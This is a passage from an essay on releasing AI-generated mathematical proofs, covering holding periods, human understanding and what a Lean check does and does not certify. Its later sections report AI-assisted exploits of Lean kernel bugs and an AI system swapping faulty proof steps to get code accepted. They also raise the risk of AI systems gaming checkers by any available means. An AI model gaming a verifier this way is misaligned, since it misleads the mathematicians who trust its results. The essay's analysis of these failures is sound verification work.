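OpenAI's other two results of 26 October had different people overseeing them and different release strategies. Comparing them with Yang–Mills theory suggests that no single holding period would suit every field.

The result in harmonic analysis is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture in all dimensions. The conjecture says that a wave may be very rough at one instant but should be smoother, by a definite amount, when averaged over a stretch of time. DoNews notes that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture, about when the frequencies of a function can be studied on a curved surface such as a sphere. Specialists stated all of these conjectures precisely long ago, so a reviewer has a standard version to compare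 with the Lean file. Quantum field theorists had no equally settled test for whether a construction counted as Yang–Mills.

Keeping a proof like this private would affect people working on any of the three conjectures. Even the order in which a company publishes related results can waste reviewers' time. OpenAI's 6 October release included a manuscript on the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. A specialist who started reading it that day learned 20 days later that the company had a proof covering every dimension.

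The Exponential Time Hypothesis also has a short, standard statement. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm solves every case in time 2^(δ*n*). To disprove it, OpenAI's model had to show that such an algorithm exists for every positive δ.

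Delay would have done more harm here than for Yang–Mills theory, because computer scientists have used the hypothesis as an assumption in many papers, typically to show that some other problem has no fast algorithm. During a hold, anyone proving another such theorem would have been relying on a false assumption. Physicists, by contrast, had been calculating with Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it existed, and they could keep doing so during a month's hold.

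Holding back a result makes most sense when its formal statement is hard to judge and few people would change their plans on hearing the result. Yang–Mills existence meets both conditions about as well as any famous problem could, so it is a poor guide to when results in the rest of mathematics should be held back.

### What waiting costs

How much work a hold wastes depends on how much researchers know in the meantime. OpenAI announced in its 21 September post, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it had started training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, in addition to Navier–Stokes. It wrote that the model's pace had surprised its own mathematicians and that it was discussing how best to inform the community, but it did not say which problems these were. The manuscripts came out 15 days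 later.

If three people were working on each of 100 problems (three is a guess to show the scale), the 15 days of silence cast doubt on about 4,500 person-days of research. That doesn't count the people who worried even though the model had not solved their problems. AGMAI could do little about this. Hairer mentioned that its members had obvious confidentiality requirements, so a member who learned that the model had solved a colleague's problem probably could not have warned the colleague.

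OpenAI could have avoided most of this harm by naming the problems and withholding only the proofs. It did name the theorems on 26 October, which was a real improvement. Some of the proofs may fail, but a researcher who knows that a proof exists, and that nobody outside OpenAI has checked it, can at least decide what to do.

News of withheld results also tends to leak, and a rumour can start a race. OpenAI began its own work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected with Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two did have work in the area, but they were holding it back so they could post a polished paper and its formalization together, the kind of delay that the Yang–Mills committee recommends. OpenAI's agents reached their solution about 88 hours after the first of them started. In that time they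 exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). After Lean had checked the proof, OpenAI contacted the pair and offered to release the results at the same time.

Alpöge and Buckmaster prepared their paper carefully, which gave a competitor time to finish first. OpenAI could absorb the duplicated effort, and a second route to a result has some value. A doctoral student who spends a year on a problem that has already been solved gets much less out of it. The episode also shows that a voluntary hold is hard to sustain while several laboratories compete, because each knows that another could solve the same problem in a week and publish at once.

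A laboratory that releases results only after Lean has checked them will tend to favour the fields that Mathlib covers well. The October result in quantum field theory waited weeks longer for its formalization than the other two results. Length and difficulty may explain some of the difference, but missing groundwork is a common obstacle in this part of physics. When Douglas and three co-authors formalized some quantum field theory in Lean, their original release had to assume three known theorems. One was Minlos' theorem, which is used to define probabilities on infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of fields. By March 2026 the group and other Lean users had proved or avoided all three assumptions, so the work depended only on Lean and Mathlib.

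If results had to be verified in Lean before release, researchers in fields that Mathlib covers poorly would wait longest to learn that an AI system had solved their problems. The public would also get a distorted picture of where AI is strong, because the early releases would come from the fields that are easiest to formalize. A fixed deadline limits both effects. If every result is released within, say, three weeks, and those not yet checked in Lean are labeled, a gap in Mathlib can delay a result by three weeks at most.

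## Sorting results by whether anyone understands them

Early release and a hold both sort results by how well someone has checked them. Many mathematicians would rather sort results by whether anybody understands them, because Lean can accept a proof that nobody can explain. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) sums up the usual criticism of AI-generated Lean proofs with the headline "Humanity learned nothing (so far)". The "so far" matters because people can come to understand a proof months after it appears, so a result can change groups even if its proof stays the same.

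AGMAI bases its recommendations on this distinction. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends that they post a preprint, submit the paper to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians have always done. If nobody understands the paper yet, the laboratory has extra duties, including funding the people who work out the proof. AGMAI mentions formalization only for these papers, as the fourth of five requests about the initial release. In this scheme, a Lean proof partly makes up for the lack of a person who can vouch for the argument.

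AGMAI's heading for the second group refers to papers "not yet understood by anybody", but the text below it refers to output that the people who prompted the AI don't understand. Roman Sauer, who recognized his own technique in two of OpenAI's October solutions, may well have understood parts of them better than anyone at the company. The second wording is easier to apply because a laboratory only has to ask its own staff, not every expert in the world.

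### Four results in a grid

Maryna Viazovska won the Fields Medal in 2022 for her work on how densely spheres can be packed in eight dimensions. Specialists had accepted her proofs years before they were formally verified. According to The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'*, mathematicians working with Gauss, an AI formalization model from Math, Inc., finished the verification in February 2026.

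The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the same Lean status, but mathematicians were in a very different position when it came out. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge released no traditional paper in English and that his 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code humans have ever written. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that opposes the laboratories' approach, responded at once that no human being could reasonably claim to be responsible for the document, or even to understand it (AHM, 2026). It also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct. The Lean community's checks dealt with the doubt about correctness, but not with the complaint that no one could understand the proof or take responsibility for it.

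A proof can also be understood but unchecked. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis (2026) recalls that the proof of what he considers his best theorem came to him while he was preparing a conference talk. He had time only to add an informal remark to the last slide, and he never wrote the proof down. No referee or proof assistant can check a proof that exists only in its author's head. A likely AI example comes from First Proof, which tests AI systems on research-level problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers and that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. The graders had to follow an answer to pass it, but Johnson doesn't say whether anyone also formalized it.

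The last group probably includes most of the 419 October manuscripts that had no formal proof of their main result.

| | A mathematician understands the proof | Nobody understood the proof at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Lean-checked** | Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs | Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| **Not Lean-checked** | Bessis's unwritten theorem | Most October manuscripts without a formal proof |

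A laboratory that sorts results by whether they have been verified in Lean would put the Riemann proof in the same tier as Viazovska's proofs and consider its work finished. AGMAI instead groups Viazovska's proofs with Bessis's theorem, and under this division Anthropic still has to make sure that people come to understand the Riemann proof.

### How theorems come to be believed

The case for putting understanding first began as an argument about software. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis attacked the idea that programmers should write formal proofs that their programs work. They presented an early version at a conference and published the well-known one in 1979.

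"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after other people have read it, refereed it, discussed it, put it in their own words, generalized it, used it and connected it with other theorems, not because they think its proof could be translated into formal logic. Paul Cohen's method of forcing, which shows that certain statements can't be derived from the usual axioms of set theory, went through this process. Very few logicians believed Cohen's proofs when he announced his results in 1964. By 1976, graduate students routinely learned forcing, and it was essential to half of a random selection of papers from the field's main journal.

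The three wrote that proofs about programs would never get this treatment, because they are long and dull and concern a single piece of software. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line routine to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find the message "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof. They argued that because nobody would read the proof, it shouldn't make anyone much surer that the program worked.

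They turned out to be too pessimistic about software. Recto (2020), in *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses*, points to CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, an operating system kernel, both of which have formal proofs of correctness that engineers take seriously. Their own examples from mathematics show how badly the social process can go wrong. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years, and well-known mathematicians later rediscovered it and convinced their colleagues again. In another case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find the other's mistake, and the Japanese group reconsidered only after a third team sided with the Americans. A proof assistant would have been very useful, because at most one of the two proofs could have passed.

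### Specification, regress and utility

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, applied the argument to AI mathematics in November 2026. *The Industrialization of Noise* calls OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". It puts the number of Lean-checked papers at 162, well below the 300 formalized results OpenAI had reported by 9 October, but its three objections don't depend on the count.

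DeMillo and Lipton use "specification" to mean the problem of getting the definitions right. Euler's formula says that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Euler couldn't exclude such shapes because the necessary concepts didn't exist in 1750, and mathematicians argued for another century before they had a definition that worked. An AI system that writes its own definitions can make the same kind of mistake, as OpenAI's overly weak formal theorem for Yang–Mills theory shows. Lean had accepted the Navier–Stokes proof two months before DeMillo and Lipton predicted that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, so their prediction goes too far.

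The "regress" is the question of who checks the checker. Fallible people wrote Lean, and it runs on other software. DeMillo and Lipton's most worrying evidence is a series of bugs found in the summer of 2026, when an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed both Lean and an independent checker called Nanoda. But they are wrong to claim that a reader must also trust the language model's reasoning, because Lean's kernel rejects a bad step whoever wrote it.

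Their last objection, "utility", applies even if the definitions and the software are perfect. In their view, mathematicians value a proof for techniques they can reuse on other problems. A machine-verified proof that nobody can read conveys one bit of information, whether or not it is verified. They conclude that an OpenAI manuscript has effectively zero utility if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it.

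### A long proof of a short statement

The Riemann hypothesis is a hard test for this position, because the original paper named it as the kind of theorem that gets a full social process. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought that mathematicians pay attention to theorems that are simple to state, and that proofs about programs would go unread largely because the statements they prove are so messy. Alpöge's proof is 850 times as long as the one in their story about the programmer, but the statement it proves is short, and every number theorist cares about it. By the paper's reasoning, people will try hard to understand the proof.

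The specification objection has very little force here, because specialists had already agreed on Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that the need for this kind of agreement is the part of the 1979 paper's argument that still holds. One formal check can rest on another, but eventually a person has to judge that a formal object means what mathematicians intended. Mathematicians therefore still need the social process, but to establish correctness they can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. This takes little work for the zeta function, but it took a lot for Yang–Mills theory.

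People can also use a checked theorem before they understand its proof. Number theorists have published many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and the proof of the hypothesis makes their conclusions unconditional. DeMillo and Lipton play this down, remarking that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing the "if" clauses and that conditional results are valid anyway. But until November nobody knew whether the conclusions of these results were true, and finding out is a large gain even if no one edits the old papers. In their essay, DeMillo and Lipton mention the hypothesis only to say that showing 60% of the zeros to be on the line instead of 40% would be minor compared with Riemann's original conjecture. They don't consider a proof covering all the zeros, which arrived that same month.

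The utility objection is much stronger when it concerns the ideas inside the proof. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who is far friendlier to the October release, agrees on this point. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas in OpenAI's papers if and when they understand them, and he counts this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. If a laboratory releases only a Lean file, other mathematicians can cite the result but still have to work out the method.

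Some critics think that even knowing a theorem is true is worth less when no person has checked the proof. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof is special because a reader can in principle check it alone, without taking anyone's word for it. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He sees proof as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic, and he wants mathematicians to keep playing the skeptic themselves. This describes well how people learn mathematics, but as an objection to using a checked theorem, it would also rule out using published theorems whose proofs one has never read. Mathematicians do that constantly, as De Toffoli and Duede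 acknowledge. With an AI-generated proof, however, there may be no colleague who has read it and can answer a question about it.

### Credit for explaining a proof

Someone has to turn these proofs into mathematics people can learn, and the profession has never rewarded that work well. Bessis jokes that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn zero points and exposition earns negative points. He distinguishes "official math", which is formally deriving theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental pictures mathematicians use to find theorems.

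David Bessis's main evidence is his own career. In an unpublished preprint, he introduced two definitions that he considers his real innovation. Other people cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book uses its terminology. But his reputation came from a later paper, in which he used one of the definitions to settle a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups. He calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician. As long as the same people produced both, rewarding theorems also rewarded the concepts behind them, but this no longer holds when an AI system produces theorems by the hundred.

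Bessis had hoped that some young mathematician would develop the remark on his last slide into a theory. He now thinks this was foolish, because by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". A laboratory that publishes hundreds of solutions could remove that incentive for hundreds of problems, whether or not Lean has checked the solutions. DeMillo and Lipton report a similar warning from Terence Tao, who thinks that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" a subject by discouraging people from looking for more illuminating routes.

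The 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October tried to restore the incentive to explain proofs. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments stop placing primary value on the first demonstration of a result, especially where someone can get the argument from an AI tool with little work. It describes turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as an important contribution, and recommends that hiring committees, promotion rubrics and recommendation letters recognize such work. It also proposes that a paper using a theorem cite whichever reference will help the reader most, so a clear exposition could receive the citations that now go to whoever was first.

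The citation rule is probably the easiest of these proposals to adopt, since any author can follow it right away. Changing hiring is harder, because a department that hires a good expositor has to trust that other departments will value the same skill when that person next applies for a job. The report also says that when a paper's authors have no clearly separate roles, they should together understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and that no formal or AI check replaces this. By that standard, nobody fills the author's role for the 722 manuscripts that list only "OpenAI" as author.

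### Certifying that someone understands

A tier for understood papers needs a test of understanding, and none exists that is comparable to the kernel's check of proofs. Panidapu, in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, describes Tao's division of the work into generating, verifying and digesting a proof. Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". Philosophers haven't settled the matter either. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, starts from the ways people talk about understanding in mathematics. This is sensible, but it is far from a criterion that a repository could apply to 722 files.

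AGMAI's first route depends on a mathematician's own claim to understand a result, which can be sincere but mistaken. The mathematicians who rediscovered Kempe's argument presumably felt they understood it. A label reading "understood by a named mathematician" would not guarantee correctness, so readers would still want to know whether Lean had checked the proof, but they would know whom to ask about it.

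DeMillo and Lipton suggest a more demanding test, a short talk at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts for these talks without certifying that the results are correct. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract and send a representative who can explain the result, defend its formal definitions and answer questions from the audience. A speaker who had only memorized a summary would soon struggle. The test can't handle hundreds of results at once, which DeMillo and Lipton would consider an advantage. A good talk shows that the speaker understands the main ideas, but not that every step is right. The test would work well as evidence for a status label on the few results that matter most.

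Formal proofs are also less opaque than critics suggest, because people can study and rewrite them. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program, proposes in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) treating an unreadable proof like a program and searching for a shorter equivalent. Software could replace long passages with references to concepts already in a library such as Mathlib, and could turn an argument that occurs fifty times into a single lemma. He admits that many people doubt comprehension can be so simple, but answers that elegance and abstraction often make a proof shorter too. His suggestion that critics are changing their standards is less convincing, because DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis complained about unreadable proofs decades before an AI system could produce an interesting one.

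AxiomProver, an AI system, received a file containing three theorem statements in combinatorics and no solutions, and it returned formal statements and complete Lean proofs. People then wrote *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026) for human readers, without using AI. The paper warns that AxiomProver's proofs may not at first glance resemble the human account, and that a Lean file is difficult to make readable because the code is written for a type-checker. The three theorems still reached the tier of results that are both checked and understood, but the same approach may not work on 17 million lines.

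### The request to stop

AGMAI would prefer that the second route didn't exist. It first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, which would still allow AI mathematics on models that other scientists can use. Alonso (2026) explains in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* that AGMAI closes by calling for equitable access, so that science doesn't split into those who have the strongest tools and those who don't. One reader, Capucci (2026), liked both requests and took them to mean that laboratories would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians access to frontier models.

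Access to models would also affect how many results arrive without anyone who understands them. A specialist who asks a model about her own problem knows the literature and has a reason to work through the answer. Giving specialists access wouldn't entirely solve the problem, since people with a public model can post proofs they can't follow.

The day after OpenAI's October release, AHM's *Statements* (2026) accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson dismissed that complaint by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. He said AHM speaks for its members and not for mathematicians in general, though he wants the community to keep pressing AI companies to behave better. András Juhász of Oxford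 gave a more careful reply in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he sees no case for keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

OpenAI has refused to slow down. *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive acknowledged the disruption to mathematics but said the work must continue, and TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI’s science blitz* describes the same refusal. OpenAI had argued in September that these capabilities hold substantial promise because mathematics is a fundamental science whose discoveries may have a wide range of applications. That is a fair answer to anyone who wants the research to end, but it doesn't address AGMAI's question of why the research has to happen on models that other mathematicians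 can't use.

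## What a Lean check certifies and what it leaves open

Early release, holds and sorting by understanding all use Lean to settle whether a result is correct, so readers need to know what "checked in Lean" means. Lean certifies that a formal statement follows from a short list of axioms. Readers usually want to know whether the theorem in the paper is true, which is a slightly different question. A 12 November post on the Xena blog lists four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Does it contain a complete proof of exactly that statement? And does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel? Its author had no reason to expect OpenAI's October files to fail, but pointed out that for many of the papers nobody had yet run all the tests.

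### Whether the formal statement matches the paper

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. With the letters changed, the Xena post's attempt to state it in Lean is:

```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero. If *x*, *y* and *z* are all 0 and *n* is 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To fix the statement, the author would have to add the condition that *x* and *y* are positive.

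The faulty version has no Lean proof, but its negation is easy to prove, so someone could announce with a valid Lean check that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. This matters because many of the AI results are disproofs. A statement that is too easy is just as dangerous. If the author had accidentally limited *n* to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof based on Fermat's own seventeenth-century argument. OpenAI's first formal theorem for Yang–Mills theory was too weak in a similar way.

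A more common problem in the October release was Lean code for a theorem other than the paper's main one. Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and the post's author has the impression that the company released whatever it had while some formalizations were still incomplete. Paper 194, for example, is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open in commutative algebra since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. The post's author calls the corollary "already an impressive achievement", but readers still have to rely on the written proof to judge whether the conjecture is true.

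Removing these 38 cuts the verified tier from 290 results to 252. If each theorem corresponds to one manuscript, the tier falls from about 40% of the 719 remaining manuscripts to 35%. The new total is 48 fewer than the 300 "top-line results" that OpenAI said it had formalized, although the company and the blog may not have counted the same things. If every paper with Lean code were labeled as verified, about one in eight of those labels would be wrong. Paper 194 belongs with the unformalized results, with a note that Lean has checked one of its corollaries.

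### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

An expert can spot the mistake in the Fermat example because the statement fits on one line and uses only basic arithmetic. Other statements use concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define, so whoever formalizes the theorem has to define them first. If a definition is wrong, the theorem means something different, even though its final statement reads the same.

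The Hodge conjecture shows how much work this can involve. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain algebraic features of a geometric space all come from smaller geometric pieces inside it. Mathlib lacks definitions such as the cycle class map, which assigns an algebraic object to each geometric piece. Someone has proposed a formal statement of the conjecture for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems written in Lean. According to Xena, that statement depends on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. This code is longer than many complete Lean proofs, though it only states the conjecture.

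The classification of finite simple groups is a finished theorem with the same difficulty. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom, the company behind AxiomProver, announced a Lean proof. The formal statement is in a file in Tau Ceti, the library that AI contributors write, and that file imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups. The Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

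The author considers the existence of the proof to be by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and Lean would reject any proof of it. But the proof doesn't protect against definitions that are too broad. If one entry on the list included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivial, and Lean would still accept the proof. A person has to read the definitions to rule that out.

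A small audit suggests that mistakes are concentrated in the part that people have to read. In November the AI-written website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* used Xena's four questions to audit 26 of its own Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26. AI agents then compared the sentences on the site with the formal statements and found thirteen that claimed more than the files proved. They left another twenty discrepancies for later, mostly cases where a file proved something exact about its own definition but the page described the real object. One website's audit of itself is a poor sample of AI mathematics, but the kernels would have accepted the files both before and after the corrections.

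### Whether the code compiles

A status label also depends on somebody having run the code. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena author to look at the 13 million lines of Lean. The author would not make any claim about the code until it had compiled, which took a borrowed machine far larger than an ordinary computer. The author also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a Lean file can run arbitrary commands as it compiles and could in theory delete the reader's files.

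A successful build is weak evidence that a Lean file proves what it appears to prove. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files that all end with the message "Build completed successfully". One correctly proves that 2 + 2 = 4, but five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and another that 1 is prime. Three of the six misleading files use altered definitions or types, so a familiar-looking formula can mean something else. Every kernel accepts these three, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice. Two others use an unproved axiom or a placeholder, which appears in Lean's list of axioms. The last file bypasses the kernel, so a tool has to replay its proof through a kernel to detect the problem.

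Code that fails to compile may still contain a correct proof. Two of Artificial Wasteland's 26 files stopped compiling after updates to Lean, and the repairs changed no theorem. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions had named the Lean release to use. A status label should therefore include the release, or a reader with a newer one may see errors and conclude that the proof is wrong.

### Whether the code proves the theorem as stated

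In Lean's usual editor, a blue double tick appears beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The tick can appear even if the proof uses an earlier lemma that contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through its lemmas. A complete proof needs at most Lean's three standard axioms. A hidden `sorry` appears in the list as an extra axiom, as does any axiom the author has added. noze reports that the ten main files in OpenAI's August release contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no native evaluation.

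Native evaluation speeds up long calculations by letting Lean run compiled machine code and accept the answer without the kernel checking every step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a case where this led to a false proof. The security company was using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code when it found a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte slice at a very distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but its compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and the company used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug, and the axiom list would have shown that the proof relied on native evaluation. Lean's developers corrected the function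 in September.

Comparator automates these checks. Lean's developers recommend it for any proof that might be "malicious", which they take to include every AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. Somebody the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The laboratory supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. Comparator builds both in a sandbox, to stop code in the solution from tampering with the test. According to Lean's *Comparator*, a pass means that the theorem statements in the two files are identical, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator also compares every definition the statement uses, so it catches a solution that redefines a symbol to make the theorem easier to prove.

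Comparator tests solutions against whatever statement the challenge file contains, even if it is the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Riemann hypothesis already had a trusted statement in Mathlib, but OpenAI wrote its own challenge files for the October release. The one for paper 194 contains the corollary, so the paper could pass comparator without anyone having checked the proof of Lech's conjecture. Someone outside the laboratory therefore has to compare the challenge file with the paper before "passed comparator" means much.

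Comparator is also not enough on its own when a question's answer isn't known in advance. In an example from its documentation, a challenge asks the solver to supply a proposition P and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when P is. The intended answer for P is "true" or "false", but a solver can define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The kernel accepts this proof because it is valid, so Lean's developers require an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every challenge with a blank of this kind.

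### Whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel

The kernel is software and can have bugs, and in the summer of 2026 AI systems became good at finding them. Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce the invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that DeMillo and Lipton cite, and published it on 25 July. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean accepted Kumar's file, which contained no `sorry`.

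skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts Leonardo de Moura's account of the bug. Lean users can define new types, and the kernel builds auxiliary types to handle some of the more complicated definitions. If a definition had a parameter that none of its objects used, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression there and obtain a proof of a contradiction. The part of Lean that reads ordinary code would have caught it, so an attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

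Comparator alone offered no protection because it used the same kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). An independent kernel should have stopped the proof, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, did check the spot that Lean's kernel missed. But the Collatz file also passed a week-old version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug, which nanoda's users had only just reported and fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

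De Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). By 14 September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported three more ways to prove a contradiction in Lean, all found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes the fixes.

| Bug | Fixed in Lean | Whether nanoda stopped the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| An unused parameter escaped checking | 28 July | Yes in the current version, no in the one from a week earlier |
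| The answer to a test depended on which tests had run before | 14 September | Yes |
| The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify an expression | 14 September | No |
| A counter overflowed and corrupted the computer's memory | 14 September | Yes, because nanoda does not run on the affected software |

A current copy of nanoda would have stopped three of the four, which is a good reason to use a second kernel, and preferably several. Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and comparator's `--paranoid` option checks a proof with several of them. One of the new kernels, con-leche, has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a contradiction.

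These bugs give little reason to doubt an ordinary Lean proof. All three September bugs require deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician formalizing a theorem is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The risk is greater with an AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted by any available means. Rechecking the file with updated kernels is an easy precaution, and if the status label lists the kernels and their versions, readers can see when another check is due.

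### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

A paper can pass all four tests and still contain a wrong argument, because Lean checks the Lean proof and not the written one. The most prominent example of a mismatch between the two is OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*. Its main theorem describes a fluid flow that starts from rest and reaches unbounded speed in finite time, although its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The theorem involves an outside force to set the fluid moving, which the official prize problem allows. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with OpenAI's Lean proof and found that the Lean proof does not follow the written argument.

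They begin with a small experiment that shows how this can happen. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That factorization is wrong, since at *x* = 0 it gives −1 while the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean had verified the theorem but not the proof ChatGPT was given, which was still wrong. An AI system whose only target is code that Lean accepts will tend to replace faulty steps.

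In the Navier–Stokes paper, one mismatch is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an operator *N*, which differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and the problem of undoing *N* to recover the original function. OpenAI's paper and its Lean code contain these two bounds:

- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ in *C*ᵐ ≤ constant × ‖*F*‖ in *C*ᵐ⁺⁴
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ in *C*ᵐ ≤ constant × ‖*F*‖ in *C*ᵐ⁺⁵

Here *C*ᵐ measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order *m*. The paper uses four extra derivatives of *F* to control *m* derivatives of the answer, while the Lean proof uses five. The Lean bound is therefore weaker and doesn't establish the lemma as printed.

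The printed version seems to be fine anyway. The paper splits *F* into waves with frequencies *k*. Taking *m* derivatives multiplies a wave by about |*k*|ᵐ, and undoing *N* multiplies it by at most about |*k*|. A bound on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* limits the wave's size to at most about |*k*|⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁴⁾. Multiplying these gives |*k*|⁻³, which has a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof instead uses a sum with exponent 4, which requires one more derivative. It therefore doesn't cover the printed version, and readers have to check that by hand. This takes a few minutes if they accept the paper's earlier bound for undoing *N*.

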